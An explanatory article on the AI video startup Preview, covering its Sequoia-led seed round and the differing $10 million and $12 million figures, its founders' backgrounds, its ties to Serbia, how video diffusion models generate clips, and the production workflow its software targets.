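# The $12 Million Raised by the Serbian-Founded AI Video Startup Preview

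## The financing: how much was raised, from whom and on what terms

The startup Preview sells software for making films and advertisements with generative AI. Stefan Fejes and Veljko Tornjanski, two friends from Novi Sad in Serbia, founded it. On 13 August 2026, news sites in Serbia and Romania reported that the company had raised $12 million. Sequoia Capital, a Californian venture capital firm and early backer of Apple and Google, led the investment. The other named investors are The General Partnership, a smaller venture firm in San Francisco, and the angel investor Badrul Farooqi.

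Nearly all public information about the deal comes from the company or Sequoia. Neither has published a valuation, a budget or a revenue figure, and there are two different figures for the amount raised.

Sequoia describes the deal as a seed round, which is a startup's first sizeable sale of shares to professional investors, usually before it has much revenue. The company issues new shares and keeps the cash to spend on growth. One firm, the lead investor, sets the terms and usually puts in the most money, and the others generally join on those terms. The most important term is the price, usually expressed as a post-money valuation, which is the value of the whole company implied by the price of the new shares, including the new money. In an example from PitchBook, a company that collects data on private firms, an investor who pays $10 million for 10% of a company values it at $100 million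 post-money. Subtracting the new cash gives a pre-money valuation of $90 million, which is what the two sides thought the business was worth before the investment. The percentage sold is called the dilution, because existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company. Any two of these numbers (cash, percentage, valuation) determine the third. Only the approximate amount of cash is public for Preview, so the other two can't be calculated.

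### Ten million dollars or twelve

*Srpski startap Preview prikupio $12 miliona!* (Uspenski, 2026), published on the technology site Netokracija, reports that Preview had raised $12 million "to date" in investments led by Sequoia. *Doi sârbi au obținut 12 milioane dolari de la Sequoia* (Tătaru, 2026), published the same day on the Romanian site StartupCafe, describes the whole $12 million as a seed round. In the startup funding database VCBacked, *Preview* (2026) lists a lower total of $10 million, all from a seed round announced in August. Sequoia Capital's announcement of the deal, *Partnering with Preview*, does not give a sum.

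Fejes's own wording is probably the best guide. Tătaru links to a LinkedIn post by Fejes whose web address includes the words "raised 12m in funding to date". "To date" suggests a running total, since a founder who had raised everything at once would more naturally announce a $12 million seed round. The simplest way to reconcile the reports is therefore a $10 million seed round on top of about $2 million that Preview had raised earlier. This is an inference, because no report mentions an earlier round. VCBacked presents its $10 million as a total, so if there was earlier money, the database missed it. The $10 million figure also comes from VCBacked alone, and if it is wrong, there is no gap to explain.

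Both figures could also describe the same round. Startups often take their first money through a convertible agreement, under which the investor pays now and receives shares later, when the company next sells shares at a fixed price. Some companies include this earlier money when they announce the size of that round, and others leave it out. If Preview had $2 million of this sort, one writer could fairly report a $12 million seed round and another a $10 million one. Or Tătaru may have read "to date" as "in this round". SignalBase, a site that tracks startup funding, also lists a $12 million seed round with the same three investors, but it confuses Preview with a retail company that runs shops in SoHo and Miami, so its figure deserves little weight.

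A US securities filing could settle most of this. Companies that sell shares privately under Regulation D must file a short notice called Form D with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. According to the SEC's *What is a Form D?* (2026), the form is due within 15 days of the first sale, and anyone can read it in the SEC's online archive. If Preview's investors had bought their shares by 13 August, the form was due by 28 August. It would show how much the company had sold and when the sales began, but not the valuation. None of the coverage of Preview cites a Form D, which proves little because companies can also sell shares privately under an exemption that doesn't require one.

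The VCBacked database lists The Render Department, Inc., headquartered in San Francisco, as the company that built Preview. No other source names the company. If the listing is right, Sequoia and the other investors bought shares in an American corporation, despite what the Serbian headlines suggest, and archive records are probably under that name rather than Preview.

Sources disagree on the founding date too. Sequoia Capital's page about the company gives 2025 as the founding year and 2026 as the year Sequoia invested. Tătaru writes that the two founders started Preview at the beginning of 2026. Sequoia's date deserves more trust, because an investor checks a company's papers before it buys shares. But both could be right if Fejes and Tornjanski registered the company in 2025 and began working on it full time, or showed the product to customers, some months later. A 2025 start would also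 have given the company more time to raise an earlier $2 million.

### Who put in what

Nobody has published how much each investor contributed. Sequoia led the round and most likely contributed the most. A later section covers its stated reasons for investing.

The General Partnership manages $540 million, writes cheques of between $1 million and $15 million, and tends to lead the rounds it joins, according to *The General Partnership*, a profile by another investment firm, F4 Fund. Unusually, it also employs more than 25 engineers, recruiters, designers and sales leaders, who spend an average of nine months working inside the startups it backs. The firm earns extra shares for this work when the startup reaches agreed milestones. If Preview has such an arrangement, its investors' eventual stake will be larger than the cash alone would buy, and the founders' stake smaller. Neither Preview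 nor the firm has said whether they have one.

If The General Partnership kept to its stated minimum, it put in at least $1 million, and Sequoia and Farooqi together supplied at most $11 million of the $12 million. No public evidence shows that The General Partnership wrote an early $2 million cheque before Sequoia invested, although that would fit its cheque sizes and its habit of leading rounds. Farooqi, or investors whom no report has named, could equally have come in early.

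### A large seed round by the standards of 2026

The best public figures on seed rounds come from Carta, which keeps shareholder records for many American startups. Peter Walker, who runs Carta's data team, reported in July in *Carta Data LinkedIn* (2026) that software companies raising seed rounds over the previous six months took in a median of $4.1 million, at a median valuation of $24.3 million. He estimated that at least half the companies in his sample, which also covered later rounds, were built around AI. For AI applications alone, Walker had earlier reported a median of $4.5 million at a pre-money valuation of $20 million in *AI and Hardware Lead Hottest Startup Sectors for Seed* (2025).

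Preview's round is more than twice the size of the usual seed round if it raised $10 million, and nearly three times if it raised $12 million. Either amount is closer to the median Series A, the larger round that normally follows a seed, which was $14.4 million in the July data.

Seed valuations have climbed quickly. The median for AI companies reached a record $25 million in April, according to *Real VC Round Benchmarks Seed Through Series B* (Walker, 2026). PitchBook (2026) reports a lower median for US seed rounds, $18.4 million before the new money, but that is still more than double its 2021 level. The two sources probably differ because Walker counts only software companies that use Carta. Valuations rose much more sharply at the top of the market, where the threshold for the top 5% of Walker's sample went from $72.2 million in the second quarter of 2025 to $200.4 million a year later.

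Fewer companies are getting seed funding. Walker and Neville (2026), in *Carta Data Minute*, counted $3.8 billion of it on Carta in the first half of 2026, against $6.5 billion in the first half of 2025. The 2026 figure will rise as companies finish entering their deals, but it would have to rise by $2.7 billion to match the 2025 figure. The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026) reports that rounds of $100 million or more accounted for seven-eighths of American venture money in the same six months. Preview's $12 million is large for a seed round but a very small part of the venture business, and Sequoia can afford to lose its investment.

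Individual deals from 2026 put the size of Preview's round in context better than medians do. Seltz, which is building a web search engine for AI agents, is close to Preview in age and amount raised. It was founded in October 2025 and has 15 people, only about six of them full-time employees, according to Kahn (2026) in *Seltz, a startup rebuilding web search for AI agents, raises $12.5 million*. Ciridae, which installs AI systems in construction firms and similar businesses, raised $20 million in a seed round led by the venture firm Accel. Its co-founder told Kubinec (2026), in *Apple and Andreessen Horowitz alums raise $20 million*, that revenue had already reached the high seven figures in 2025.

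Most of the AI video and media companies closest to Preview raised less than it did. Flick, a filmmaking platform whose backers include Google's venture arm GV and the startup programme Y Combinator, announced a $6 million seed round (Chowdhry, *Flick*). Visko had raised $10 million by September (Wheatley, 2026, *After raising $10M in funding, Visko debuts Orbis, its first live model*), but it develops its own AI model for generating video, which usually costs much more than writing software around other companies' models.

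The generated-media platform each::labs had substantial sales but raised less than Seltz, which raised its round within nine months of being founded. Stanciuc (2026), in *Generative media startup each::labs raises $7M seed co-led by the EBRD*, reports that each::labs raised $7 million from a group led jointly by Revo Capital and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, though its revenue had grown fivefold to a run rate of $20 million (current sales projected over a year). Seed investors are paying for founders, location and expected growth at least as much as for sales, so Preview's revenue can't be inferred from the size of its round. The only public measure of Preview's business is Sequoia's statement that more than 100 studios actively use the product. It is unknown how many of them pay, or how much.

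### What the terms may have been

Since no valuation is public, what follows is an illustration. Suppose the seed round was $10 million and bought 20% of the company. The post-money valuation is the cash divided by the share sold:

$10 million ÷ 0.20 = $50 million

The pre-money valuation would be $40 million. The 20% assumption is reasonable, since Carta's *At early stages of VC, rising round sizes and record-breaking valuations* puts median dilution at seed and Series A between 19% and 20%, and Walker's July figure for seed is 18%. At 18%, the same $10 million would imply a post-money valuation of about $56 million. If Preview had been valued at $200.4 million, the mark for the top 5% of seed rounds, Sequoia and its partners would have received only 5% of the company.

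At July's median valuation of $24.3 million, taken as a post-money figure, an investment of $10 million would have bought 41% of Preview. Founders with a choice of investors do not sell that much at seed, because they will have to sell more shares in every later round. Nobody has disclosed Preview's valuation, but it was very probably above the median, perhaps twice the median. This partly reflects the size of the investment, since a company that raises more money for the same percentage of its shares automatically has a higher valuation.

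Databases sometimes publish valuations for companies like Preview that have not disclosed one. PitchBook's researchers calculate valuations from company filings where they can, and the firm says the results are usually within 5% to 10% of the actual figure. When the filings are insufficient, the researchers may estimate from news reports. The news reports on Preview don't give the percentage of the company sold, so any estimate based on them would have to assume the dilution, as the calculation above does.

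If the investors hold 20% after the seed round and Preview then sells 18% of itself in a Series A, their stake shrinks to 16.4% (0.20 × 0.82). To turn $10 million into $100 million, a tenfold return, they would need Preview to be worth about $610 million, or more if it sold further shares. A profitable tool used by a few hundred studios would probably not be worth that much. The investment makes sense only if a company in Preview's position can keep a good part of what studios spend on AI video, which Sequoia and the sceptics disagree about.

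### How long the money lasts, and the odds of raising more

Preview's spending is also private, so this too is an illustration. If the company had Seltz's headcount of 15, at $20,000 a month per person including taxes and overheads, and spent another $100,000 a month on computing, software and lawyers, its costs would be $400,000 a month. With no revenue, $12 million would last 30 months. If $2 million of the total came earlier and has already been spent, the remaining $10 million would last 25 months. At twice the monthly spending, the full $12 million would last 15 months.

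Revenue would make the money last longer than these figures suggest, but only if Preview charges customers more than the models cost to use. Each second of generated footage uses computing power, and teams throw away most of what they generate. If Preview sells generation below cost to win studios over, as young companies often do, heavy use will make the money run out sooner.

Cash for 30 months would last longer than the typical wait between a seed round and a Series A. SaaStr's *The State of Seed Today*, which summarises Carta's data for founders of software companies, gives a median of 2.1 years, and 1.9 years for AI startups. It recommends having cash for at least 24 months. But the slowest quarter of companies that raised a Series A took 3.4 years or more. To last 3.4 years on $12 million, Preview would have to keep its spending, net of revenue, under about $290,000 a month.

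Many startups that raise a seed round never raise a Series A. Carta's *Only 24 Percent of 2022 Seed Startups Have Reached Series A* tracks 13,466 American startups, grouped by the year of their seed round. About six in ten of those from 2016 to 2018 went on to raise a Series A, though Carta thinks its early sample inflated that share slightly. The share fell to 51% for 2020 and 24% for 2022. The 2022 companies have had less time, but that explains only part of the drop, because *Most Seed Startups Never Reach Series A Data Shows* (Walker, 2026) compares companies at the same age and finds the same decline. Of the startups that raised seed money in the last quarter of 2019, 32.6% had raised a Series A two years later. No quarterly group since the third quarter of 2021 has reached 30% in that time.

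The newest figures are somewhat better. Carta's *Seed Cohorts From 2024 Showing Better Series A Graduation* reports that 12.9% of companies that raised a seed round in the third quarter of 2024 went on to raise a Series A within a year, the highest share for any quarter since the third quarter of 2021.

A typical seed-funded startup has between a one-in-four and a one-in-two chance of reaching a Series A within about four years. Preview's chances are probably better, because it works in the sector investors currently favour, has more cash than most, and has an investor in Sequoia that can fund the next round itself if it likes the company's progress. Walker does caution that startups in the top tenth at seed are not always in the top tenth at Series A. A startup that never raises a Series A hasn't necessarily failed, since some find a buyer and others live on their own revenue, though Walker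 doubts that many choose to stop raising money after the seed.

Startups that do want a Series A face a high bar. Walker quotes an investor who turned down a startup with $1.5 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of its subscriptions) and $5 million expected the year after, saying this was no longer good enough. The investor later deleted the post, but Walker thought the reasoning defensible, because a fund that has already met several companies growing at a similar pace can wait for a faster one. Preview has not published its revenue.

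## The founders and the company's ties to Serbia

Fejes and Tornjanski have been best friends since high school in Serbia, according to Sequoia Capital, which published a photograph of them in Novi Sad in June 2026. They both worked for Veed, an online video editor run from London, and later for Vizcom, which makes AI software for industrial designers. Most of the public information about their careers comes from Sequoia or Fejes, and much more of it is about Fejes than about Tornjanski.

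Fejes first became known among programmers for 30 seconds of code, a free collection of short code snippets on GitHub, where developers share their work. According to *Stefan F*, a copy of his CV on the recruiting site Stackforce, he created the project at 18 and it has over 120,000 stars, GitHub's version of likes. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded 121,942 stars in November 2024. "Created" slightly overstates his role, since the project is in another developer's account and Fejes's own GitHub profile lists him as a co-founder.

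The project helped Fejes get a summer internship at GitHub in 2020. FITC, which runs design and technology conferences, introduced him at the time as a 20-year-old going there "all the way from Novi Sad". In the CV, he writes that he then turned down a job in San Francisco to join Veed's founding team, but he dates his start at Veed to June 2019, a year before the internship. He probably worked for Veed part-time at first and committed to it after the internship.

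Sabba Keynejad and Timur Mamedov founded Veed. Tătaru's report can be read as saying that the two friends helped to found it, but "founding team" here means early employees. Fejes describes himself as the third hire, and Tornjanski's job at Veed is not public.

### What they worked on at Veed and Vizcom

Veed began in 2018 as a browser-based video editor. Its customers included social media presenters and staff who make training videos. Sequoia Capital argued in *Partnering with Veed* that these people had to choose between expensive, hard-to-learn tools designed for film and television and simple apps that could do very little. One of Veed's most useful features was automatic subtitling, which reduced several hours of work to minutes.

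Fejes started as an engineer and became a product manager. By his own account, he ran two remote teams, about 20 people altogether, that built Veed's subtitle, translation, dubbing and voice cloning features. He credits these features with more than $20 million of the company's annual recurring revenue, which totaled a little over $30 million. Veed sells subscriptions at several levels, each with its own features and usage limits, according to the research firm Sacra. The $20 million figure is therefore hard to check even from inside the company, because it depends on an estimate of which features persuaded customers to pay.

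Veed and Preview share some problems. Video files are large, and a browser-based editor has to store and process them on its own servers for every customer. Fejes writes that Veed was rendering one video per second. More recently, Veed has also come to depend on other companies' video models. It has its own model, Fabric, but also offers Kling, Wan and Google's Veo, according to Tech Europe's *Sabba Keynejad*, and customers pay for some of these models with credits. Preview also lets users generate footage with outside models, so both companies have to charge enough to cover the model makers' fees.

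Fejes left Veed in January 2024, before it added Veo 3.1 and OpenAI's Sora 2 in October 2025. He worked on AI features inside an editor and didn't run the business of reselling generated video. Veed has since grown to $45 million in annual recurring revenue with 150 people, according to SXSW London's *Sabba Keynejad*. Fejes's CV puts the staff at over 200 in his time, so if both counts are right, the staff has shrunk.

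Fejes then spent seven months of 2024 at Filmhub, a Californian company that distributes independent films to streaming services. Filmhub is the only film company on his CV, and Sequoia's account leaves it out.

Fejes joined Vizcom in September 2024 as its first product hire. Vizcom, which a former Nvidia designer co-founded in July 2021, turns a designer's sketch into a realistic picture or a 3D model of the product. It has raised $52 million, and its customers include Ford and New Balance. Fejes's friend Tornjanski was the company's first hire and became head of AI. He probably joined in 2021 or soon after, about three years before Fejes. Sequoia writes that Fejes "led Product" at Vizcom, but he held the title of head of product only from June to August 2025.

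Vizcom is arguably closer to Preview than Veed is, although it doesn't make films. A car designer who puts in a sketch needs the picture to keep the sketch's lines, and needs to change a headlight without changing the rest of the car. Similarly, a director needs a character to look the same in forty shots. Neither can use an attractive image they can't control. Tornjanski worked on this kind of product for longer than Fejes did, so the lack of public information about him makes the team harder to judge.

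Fejes lists his job at Preview as starting in September 2025, directly after Vizcom, which supports 2025 as the founding year. He was still inviting people to request early access about eight months later, when Stackforce copied his CV, so some of the 100 or more studios that Sequoia counted in August probably began as invited testers.

### Sequoia's earlier investment in Veed

Sequoia had backed the founders' old employer four years before Preview's announcement. Keynejad, who posts under his first name, announced the deal on a forum for self-funded businesses on 3 February 2022. In *We raised $35,000,000 from Sequoia*, Sabba (2022) explained that the company, already profitable with over $6 million in annual recurring revenue, wanted outside money to hire ahead of its sales and pay for the computing that video editing needs. Sequoia Capital dates the partnership to 2021, so the two sides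 probably agreed the deal weeks or months before announcing it.

Veed had struggled to raise money earlier. Several seed investors turned the founders down, and at one point the company had only three months of cash left. Keynejad and Mamedov then began charging for the product and had 20 paying users within 48 hours. Fejes was there for most of this, so he has seen a video company survive on revenue from customers. That experience is useful to him now that Preview has raised $12 million.

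Neither Sequoia nor the founders have said how they met. They most likely met through Veed. Fejes was a senior product manager there when Sequoia invested in the company, and stayed for about two more years. Keynejad wrote that Sequoia had helped Veed before the deal, so Sequoia's staff had some contact with the business early on. At the very least, Sequoia could ask a founder it already backed what Fejes was like to work with. The link to Tornjanski is weaker, because he may have moved to Vizcom by then. Vizcom's investors could also have made the introduction, or the founders could have written to Sequoia themselves.

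If the Veed explanation is right, Sequoia knew more about Fejes than it could have learned in a few meetings, which makes its confidence in him more credible. But the investment is then weaker evidence that Preview's product stood out among its rivals, since Sequoia may have been ready to back Fejes in almost any video company. In its article on Preview, Sequoia calls Veed a pioneer of video creation but doesn't mention that it owns part of Veed.

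### Whether Preview is a Serbian startup

*Srpski startap Preview prikupio $12 miliona!* calls Preview Serbian in its headline, while VCBacked places it in San Francisco, under an American corporation. Fejes also gives San Francisco as his place of work. Neither Preview nor Sequoia has published a headcount or a list of offices, and nobody has reported where Tornjanski or the other employees work. The photograph from Novi Sad doesn't settle the question, because it could have been taken on a holiday.

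Wonder Dynamics, an earlier company that developed AI software for visual effects, had much clearer ties to Novi Sad than Preview. It had offices there and in Los Angeles and about 20 staff, according to The Recursive, a news site about startups in the region. Infostud's *Wonder Dynamics*, a profile on a Serbian jobs site, lists a street address in Novi Sad, a Serbian company number and a staff of 20 to 50. No Serbian registration has been found for Preview, though it could have one under another name.

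The main reason to call Preview Serbian is its people. Both founders grew up in Serbia, and Fejes was a well-known programmer before he worked abroad. Founders tend to hire people they know, and Novi Sad has engineers who have worked on film software. If Preview hires there, the city gets well-paid jobs, and some employees may later start their own companies or invest in others.

The founders probably still own most of Preview, even after the seed round and with shares set aside for employees. If they sold the company and lived in Serbia, much of the money could end up there.

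However, the company that owns the software and signs the contracts appears to be American. American investors generally prefer this arrangement because they know American law. It means future profits would be taxable first in the United States, and a Serbian subsidiary, if there is one, would normally earn only a modest fee for its engineers' work. The founders and the board would make decisions about hiring or selling the company from wherever they are. If the founders settle in California, they will also pay most of their taxes there.

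Corporate tax matters little for now, because a young startup that spends more than it earns has no profit to tax. Wages matter much more, and they and the payroll taxes on them go mostly to the places where employees live, so the missing headcount is important. Without employees in Serbia, Preview would be an American company whose founders come from Serbia, but ten engineers in Novi Sad would already make it worth something to the country, whatever its legal address.

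A company can also bring work to Novi Sad without being called Serbian. Veed hires remotely, and one of its senior engineers is a teaching assistant and doctoral student at the University of Novi Sad, according to The Org's *Mirko Mikac*. So far, that engineer's job is a better-documented benefit to the city than anything Preview has done there. "Serbian-founded" is the safest description of Preview until it publishes where its staff work.

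### Other Serbian founders who raised money in 2026

Serbian media use the label "Serbian" loosely. *Srpsko-američki startap Hoid prikupio $7,8 miliona za optimizaciju AI modela* (Crnjanski, 2026), published by Netokracija on 7 December 2026, called the startup Hoid "Serbian-American" because it works from both Belgrade and San Francisco. Bloomberg Adria called Hoid simply Serbian the same day. Netokracija had called Preview Serbian in August, although Hoid's presence in Serbia is better documented.

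Two other companies have a stronger claim to be called Serbian. BoolSi belongs to the science and technology park in Novi Sad and does its research there, according to *СТАРТАП ИЗ НОВОГ САДА ОСВОЈИО АМЕРИКУ!* ("Startup from Novi Sad conquers America!"), a 2026 report in the city's daily newspaper, Дневник. The newspaper presented the investment in BoolSi as proof that Serbia has the experts and the conditions to build products for the world market. SuperPlane is based in Serbia and has a team of nine, according to Stanislavova's *Serbian SuperPlane Raises €2.28M to Put AI Agents in Charge of Production* (2026). It raised the money in a pre-seed round, a smaller sale of shares before the seed round.

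| Company | Raised | Known places of work | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | $12 million to date | San Francisco | Workspace for AI video production |
| Hoid | $7.8 million | Belgrade, San Francisco | AI agent that makes models run more cheaply on different chips |
| BoolSi | $6 million | Novi Sad | Technology that turns software into custom hardware |
| SuperPlane | €2.28 million ($2.6 million) | Serbia | Software for running computer systems with AI agents |

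Preview raised the most, even if the lower figure of $10 million is correct. The comparison is rough because the companies are at different stages. Hoid's founders, who previously worked at the chip company Tenstorrent and the data company Databricks, started it in June 2026, so it raised its money faster than Preview. SuperPlane's founders had already spent more than a decade on Semaphore, a tool that tests and releases software, and still raised less than a quarter of Preview's total. The difference probably has more to do with the earlier stage of SuperPlane's round and the smaller sums European investors tend to offer than with how investors judged the founders.

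The Serbian government hopes for much bigger companies. Дневник's *СРПСКИ СТАРТАП ДОСТИГАО 1,6 МИЛИЈАРДИ ДОЛАРА* (2026) reported in September that a Serbian startup had become the country's first unicorn (a startup worth at least $1 billion), with a value of $1.6 billion. It also reported that a new national strategy was meant to produce more unicorns.

Any measure of progress will depend on which companies count as Serbian. Hoid, BoolSi and SuperPlane raised $16.4 million between them. Including Preview, which has no confirmed employees in Serbia, brings the total to $28.4 million, an increase of almost three-quarters.

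## How AI video is produced and what Preview's software does

Preview is a software workspace where a team plans, generates, reviews and stores its video, whichever models it uses. The footage comes from video models, AI systems that generate video from text, images or other video. Nothing public suggests that Preview trains its own models, so its footage can't be better than other companies' models allow. Preview can only help a team get usable shots from those models and keep track of the results.

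### How a video model makes a clip

Almost all current text-to-video generators are latent video diffusion transformers, according to *SQuad* (2026), a technical paper on making these models run more efficiently. These generators have two main parts. An autoencoder compresses video into a much smaller set of numbers, called a latent, and can turn a latent back into video. A diffusion transformer creates new latents from random noise.

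The compression is necessary because raw video contains so much data. A five-second clip at 24 frames per second has 121 frames, counting the opening one. At 1280 by 720 pixels, with three numbers for each pixel's colour, that is about 335 million numbers. Wan 2.1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, shrinks height and width by a factor of 8 and time by a factor of 4, and stores 16 numbers at each remaining position, according to *Generative Cinematographer* (2026). This reduces the clip to 31 compressed frames of 160 by 90 positions, or about 7 million numbers, 47 times fewer than in the raw video.

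Some newer models compress video more. HunyuanVideo 1.5 shrinks height and width by a factor of 16 (*FrameForge*, 2026), which leaves a quarter as many positions in each frame as a factor of 8 would. One version of Wan 2.2 shrinks them by the same factor but stores 48 numbers at each position, three times as many as Wan 2.1. The extra compression saves a lot of computing, but each position has to describe a larger patch of the picture, so small details such as the lettering on a label probably degrade first.

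Developers train the diffusion transformer by adding noise to the latents of real videos. For each number in a latent, the mixture is

mixture = (1 − t) × clean value + t × noise

where t runs from 0 (clean video) to 1 (pure noise). The network sees the mixture and has to predict the noise minus the clean value, which is the target that *GRACE* (2026) gives. Suppose the clean value is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.5. The mixture is 0.2, and the right prediction is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. Subtracting half of that from 0.2 gives 0.8 again, so a network that predicts well can remove the noise.

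To generate a new clip, the software fills a latent with random noise, uses the network to make a prediction, subtracts a small fraction of that prediction from the latent and repeats, often dozens of times. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and the final step, in which the decoder half of the autoencoder turns the finished latent into ordinary frames. Small steps work better than one large one because the first predictions are vague. The early steps mostly settle the layout of the scene, and the later ones fill in the detail.

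The user's written instructions, called the prompt, influence each of these steps. Another network first turns the words into numbers. *RGBX-Next* (2026) describes a design in which the diffusion transformer then receives the prompt through a separate mechanism called cross-attention, while HunyuanVideo 1.5 processes text and picture together. In both designs, the prompt makes some videos more likely than others but doesn't fix the position of any pixel.

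Reference images give much tighter control. *MiVE* (2026) describes one way to use them when editing existing video. The autoencoder compresses the reference image, and the software attaches the result, without added noise, to the front of the noisy latent. The network therefore has a clean picture of how the subject should look at every step. Commercial models now accept several kinds of reference at once. Seedance 2.0, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, takes text, images, video and sound, and can follow a written storyboard, according to the company's report, *Seedance 2.0* (2026).

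### Why clips are short and faces change

The computation needed to generate a clip grows faster than the clip's length. A diffusion transformer processes a clip in small blocks of positions called tokens. In *RGBX-Next*, each token covers two by two positions, so the five-second clip above has 3,600 tokens per compressed frame and 111,600 in total. Standard attention, the mechanism that keeps the parts of a clip consistent with each other, compares every token with every other one, which takes about 12 billion comparisons in each layer of the network at each step.

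A ten-second clip has nearly twice as many tokens as a five-second clip and needs 3.9 times as many comparisons. Generating 30 seconds in one go would take 34 times as many comparisons as a five-second clip, while generating six five-second clips separately takes six times as many. Total computation rises less steeply, because the rest of the network's work grows in proportion to length. Still, the founders of fal, a company that runs video models for others, say in Sequoia Capital's *The Rise of Generative Media* that computing power is the main limit on these models. Adobe's subscription page, *Firefly Pro for teams*, lists the plan's allowance as up to 70 five-second videos a month.

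Developers are working on this limit. *SQuad* proposes a kind of attention whose computing requirements grow more slowly, and Wheatley reported that the startup Visko released a model for long-form video in September. Longer clips would be of limited help to advertisers, though, because a single shot in a commercial often lasts only two or three seconds. Five-second clips are already long enough for that, and making the shots match is the harder problem.

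AI video clips often don't match because the model starts each one from fresh noise and uses no information from earlier clips. "A young baker with dark hair" fits millions of faces, and the model may produce a different one each time. To address this, PJ Accetturo, who runs the AI advertising agency Genre.ai, puts a detailed description of the scene in every prompt, according to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI.

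A reference image works better than a description, but it usually shows the character from one angle and in one light. If the next shot is from behind, the model has to generate the back of the character's head without a reference, and it may look different in the shot after that. Handles, buttons and lettering on props can change in the same way. Teams can go further by training a LoRA, a small add-on to the model, on many pictures of one character, but this takes extra work and the model's maker has to allow it.

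The random starting noise is also why teams generate so many takes, or separate attempts at a shot. The same prompt and references with different noise produce a different clip, which may be better or worse. If the baker's hand passes through the table, generating another take is often quicker than repairing the clip. Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips to get 15 usable ones for a commercial for the prediction market Kalshi, or about 20 to 27 takes per usable clip.

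That commercial was made with Google's Veo 3 in 2025, and newer models probably produce fewer unusable takes, but they still produce some. ByteDance acknowledges in its own report that Seedance 2.0's output is imperfect. Better models may not reduce the total number of takes much, since directors who get an acceptable take sooner may use the time saved to look for a better one.

### A 30-second commercial, from script to editor

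Suppose an agency is making a 30-second commercial for a green coffee flask. Mila, a baker, takes the flask to work before dawn, and a customer notices it. The commercial has 12 shots averaging 2.5 seconds, and the team generates 20 takes of each shot.

| Shot | What happens | References |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A dark street before dawn | Street |
| 2 | Mila switches off her alarm clock | Mila |
| 3 | Coffee pours into the flask | Flask |
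| 4 | Mila cycles to work | Mila, street |
| 5 | The flask rattles in its holder on the bicycle | Flask, street |
| 6 | Mila unlocks the bakery | Mila, street |
| 7 | Mila kneads dough beside the flask | Mila, flask, bakery |
| 8 | Loaves rise in the oven | Bakery |
| 9 | Mila drinks from the flask | Mila, flask, bakery |
| 10 | Mila serves the first customer | Mila, bakery |
| 11 | The customer points at the flask and Mila laughs | Mila, flask, bakery |
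| 12 | The flask stands alone on the counter | Flask, bakery |

The team generates 240 takes (12 × 20), keeps 12 and rejects 228. If each take lasts five seconds, that makes 20 minutes of footage for a 30-second commercial. Mila appears in seven shots, so the team uses one set of reference images of her for 140 takes. The flask appears in six shots and 120 takes.

The work begins with a script, which someone breaks down into a shot list like the one above. Film crews often do this in planning software such as StudioBinder, which numbers the shots, adds preparation and shooting times and produces a PDF. In AI production, the shot list is also the basis for the prompts. Accetturo has a chatbot write the prompts from the script, no more than five at a time because quality drops in longer batches, so the flask commercial would need three batches.

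The next step is the storyboard, a drawing or generated picture of each shot. On a traditional production, the storyboard and any rough animation made from it are only a plan for the crew, and the audience never sees them. invideo, which sells AI video software, says a specialist studio charges $5,000 to more than $50,000 for such planning and takes two to six weeks. In AI production, the video model can animate the picture the director approves, using it as the first frame of the clip. Mistakes in the storyboard are therefore more serious. If the picture for shot 7 shows the flask's handle on the wrong side, all 20 takes of shot 7 will start with that mistake.

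The artist then generates the takes, perhaps with more than one model. The investment firm Activant Capital describes Veo as strong in photorealism, Kling in frame-by-frame control and Seedance in scenes with several subjects. Given that description, the team might choose Seedance for the customer in shot 11 and Veo for the flask in shot 12. These differences may not last, which would matter a great deal for Preview's business, but for now they give a team a reason to use several models.

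The artist might pick the best three takes of each shot, which leaves the director 36 takes, or three minutes of footage, to watch. The agency and the client then ask for changes, and some shots need another 20 takes.

Finally, the accepted takes go to an editor, who works in a program such as Adobe Premiere or DaVinci Resolve. The editor sorts the clips into folders called bins, names and labels them, then cuts them to length and adds sound, titles and colour correction. Adobe's *Premiere AI Assistant FAQs* describes an assistant that can sort the clips and assemble a first cut.

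### Where files and decisions get lost

When each of these steps has its own application, someone has to move the files between them. The Dor Brothers, a video studio in Berlin, use at least seven products for one short video. They write prompts with ChatGPT and other chatbots, make images in Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and DALL-E, animate them with Runway or Veo, and assemble the clips in ordinary editing software. The founders of Palmier, a startup that makes an AI video editor, describe an exhausting loop of generating a clip, importing it into Premiere, finding that part of it doesn't work, and generating it again. They say this happens dozens of times per video.

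The files usually survive all this, but the information about them is easier to lose. When the artist downloads take 14 of shot 7, the prompt and settings stay in the artist's account on the generation site. The director's reason for preferring it to take 9 is in an e-mail, and the client's approval is in a review application. The editor receives a video file with a name like "final_v3". If the client later wants the same shot with the flask on the other side of the table, somebody has to work out which prompt, model and picture of Mila produced the original, and the artist who knew may have moved to another project.

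According to Sequoia Capital, teams often can't trace a finished take back to its source for rights clearance, the pre-release check that a production may lawfully use everything in it. Blackbird, an investor in the AI film company Wonder Studios, describes a "100-tab problem", in which filmmakers have to work in a mess of separate browser tools.

Most of these complaints come from companies that sell a remedy or from their investors, so they probably exaggerate how often work goes missing. DeepLearning.AI, which sells no such product, describes the same switching between tools but doesn't report any lost files. Both studios in its article got millions of views or a finished commercial from the process. But they are small teams, where one person can remember how a shot was made. The problem should be much worse on a series with dozens of artists and several rounds of approval.

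### Preview's reported features

Sequoia describes Preview as a single place where producers, directors and artists plan, generate, review and deliver video, with features that include shot lists and storyboards. The flask commercial's shot list, pictures, 240 takes and approvals would all be in one project. Sequoia doesn't mention script writing, so the agency may still need another program for that.

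The most distinctive part of the interface is a canvas joined to a timeline. A canvas is an unlimited board where people can arrange pictures, clips and notes in any order, and a timeline shows clips in the order they will play. The director could see all 20 takes of shot 7 side by side on the canvas, then watch the chosen one between shots 6 and 8 on the timeline. Seeing takes in sequence is useful because one can look good alone and still be wrong for the commercial, for example if Mila's sleeves are rolled up in shot 7 but not in shot 9. Sequoia doesn't say whether changing a take on the canvas also changes it on the timeline, which would save the most work.

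Preview also lets teams choose which model generates their video, though it can only send requests to models that are open to outside software. Sequoia's phrase "any model" therefore can't be literally true. One model may accept several images, a video and a sound file, and another only a prompt and a first frame. Preview has to convert the references for Mila and the flask into inputs each model accepts, and some of the control they provide may be lost. Sequoia hasn't published a list of the available models.

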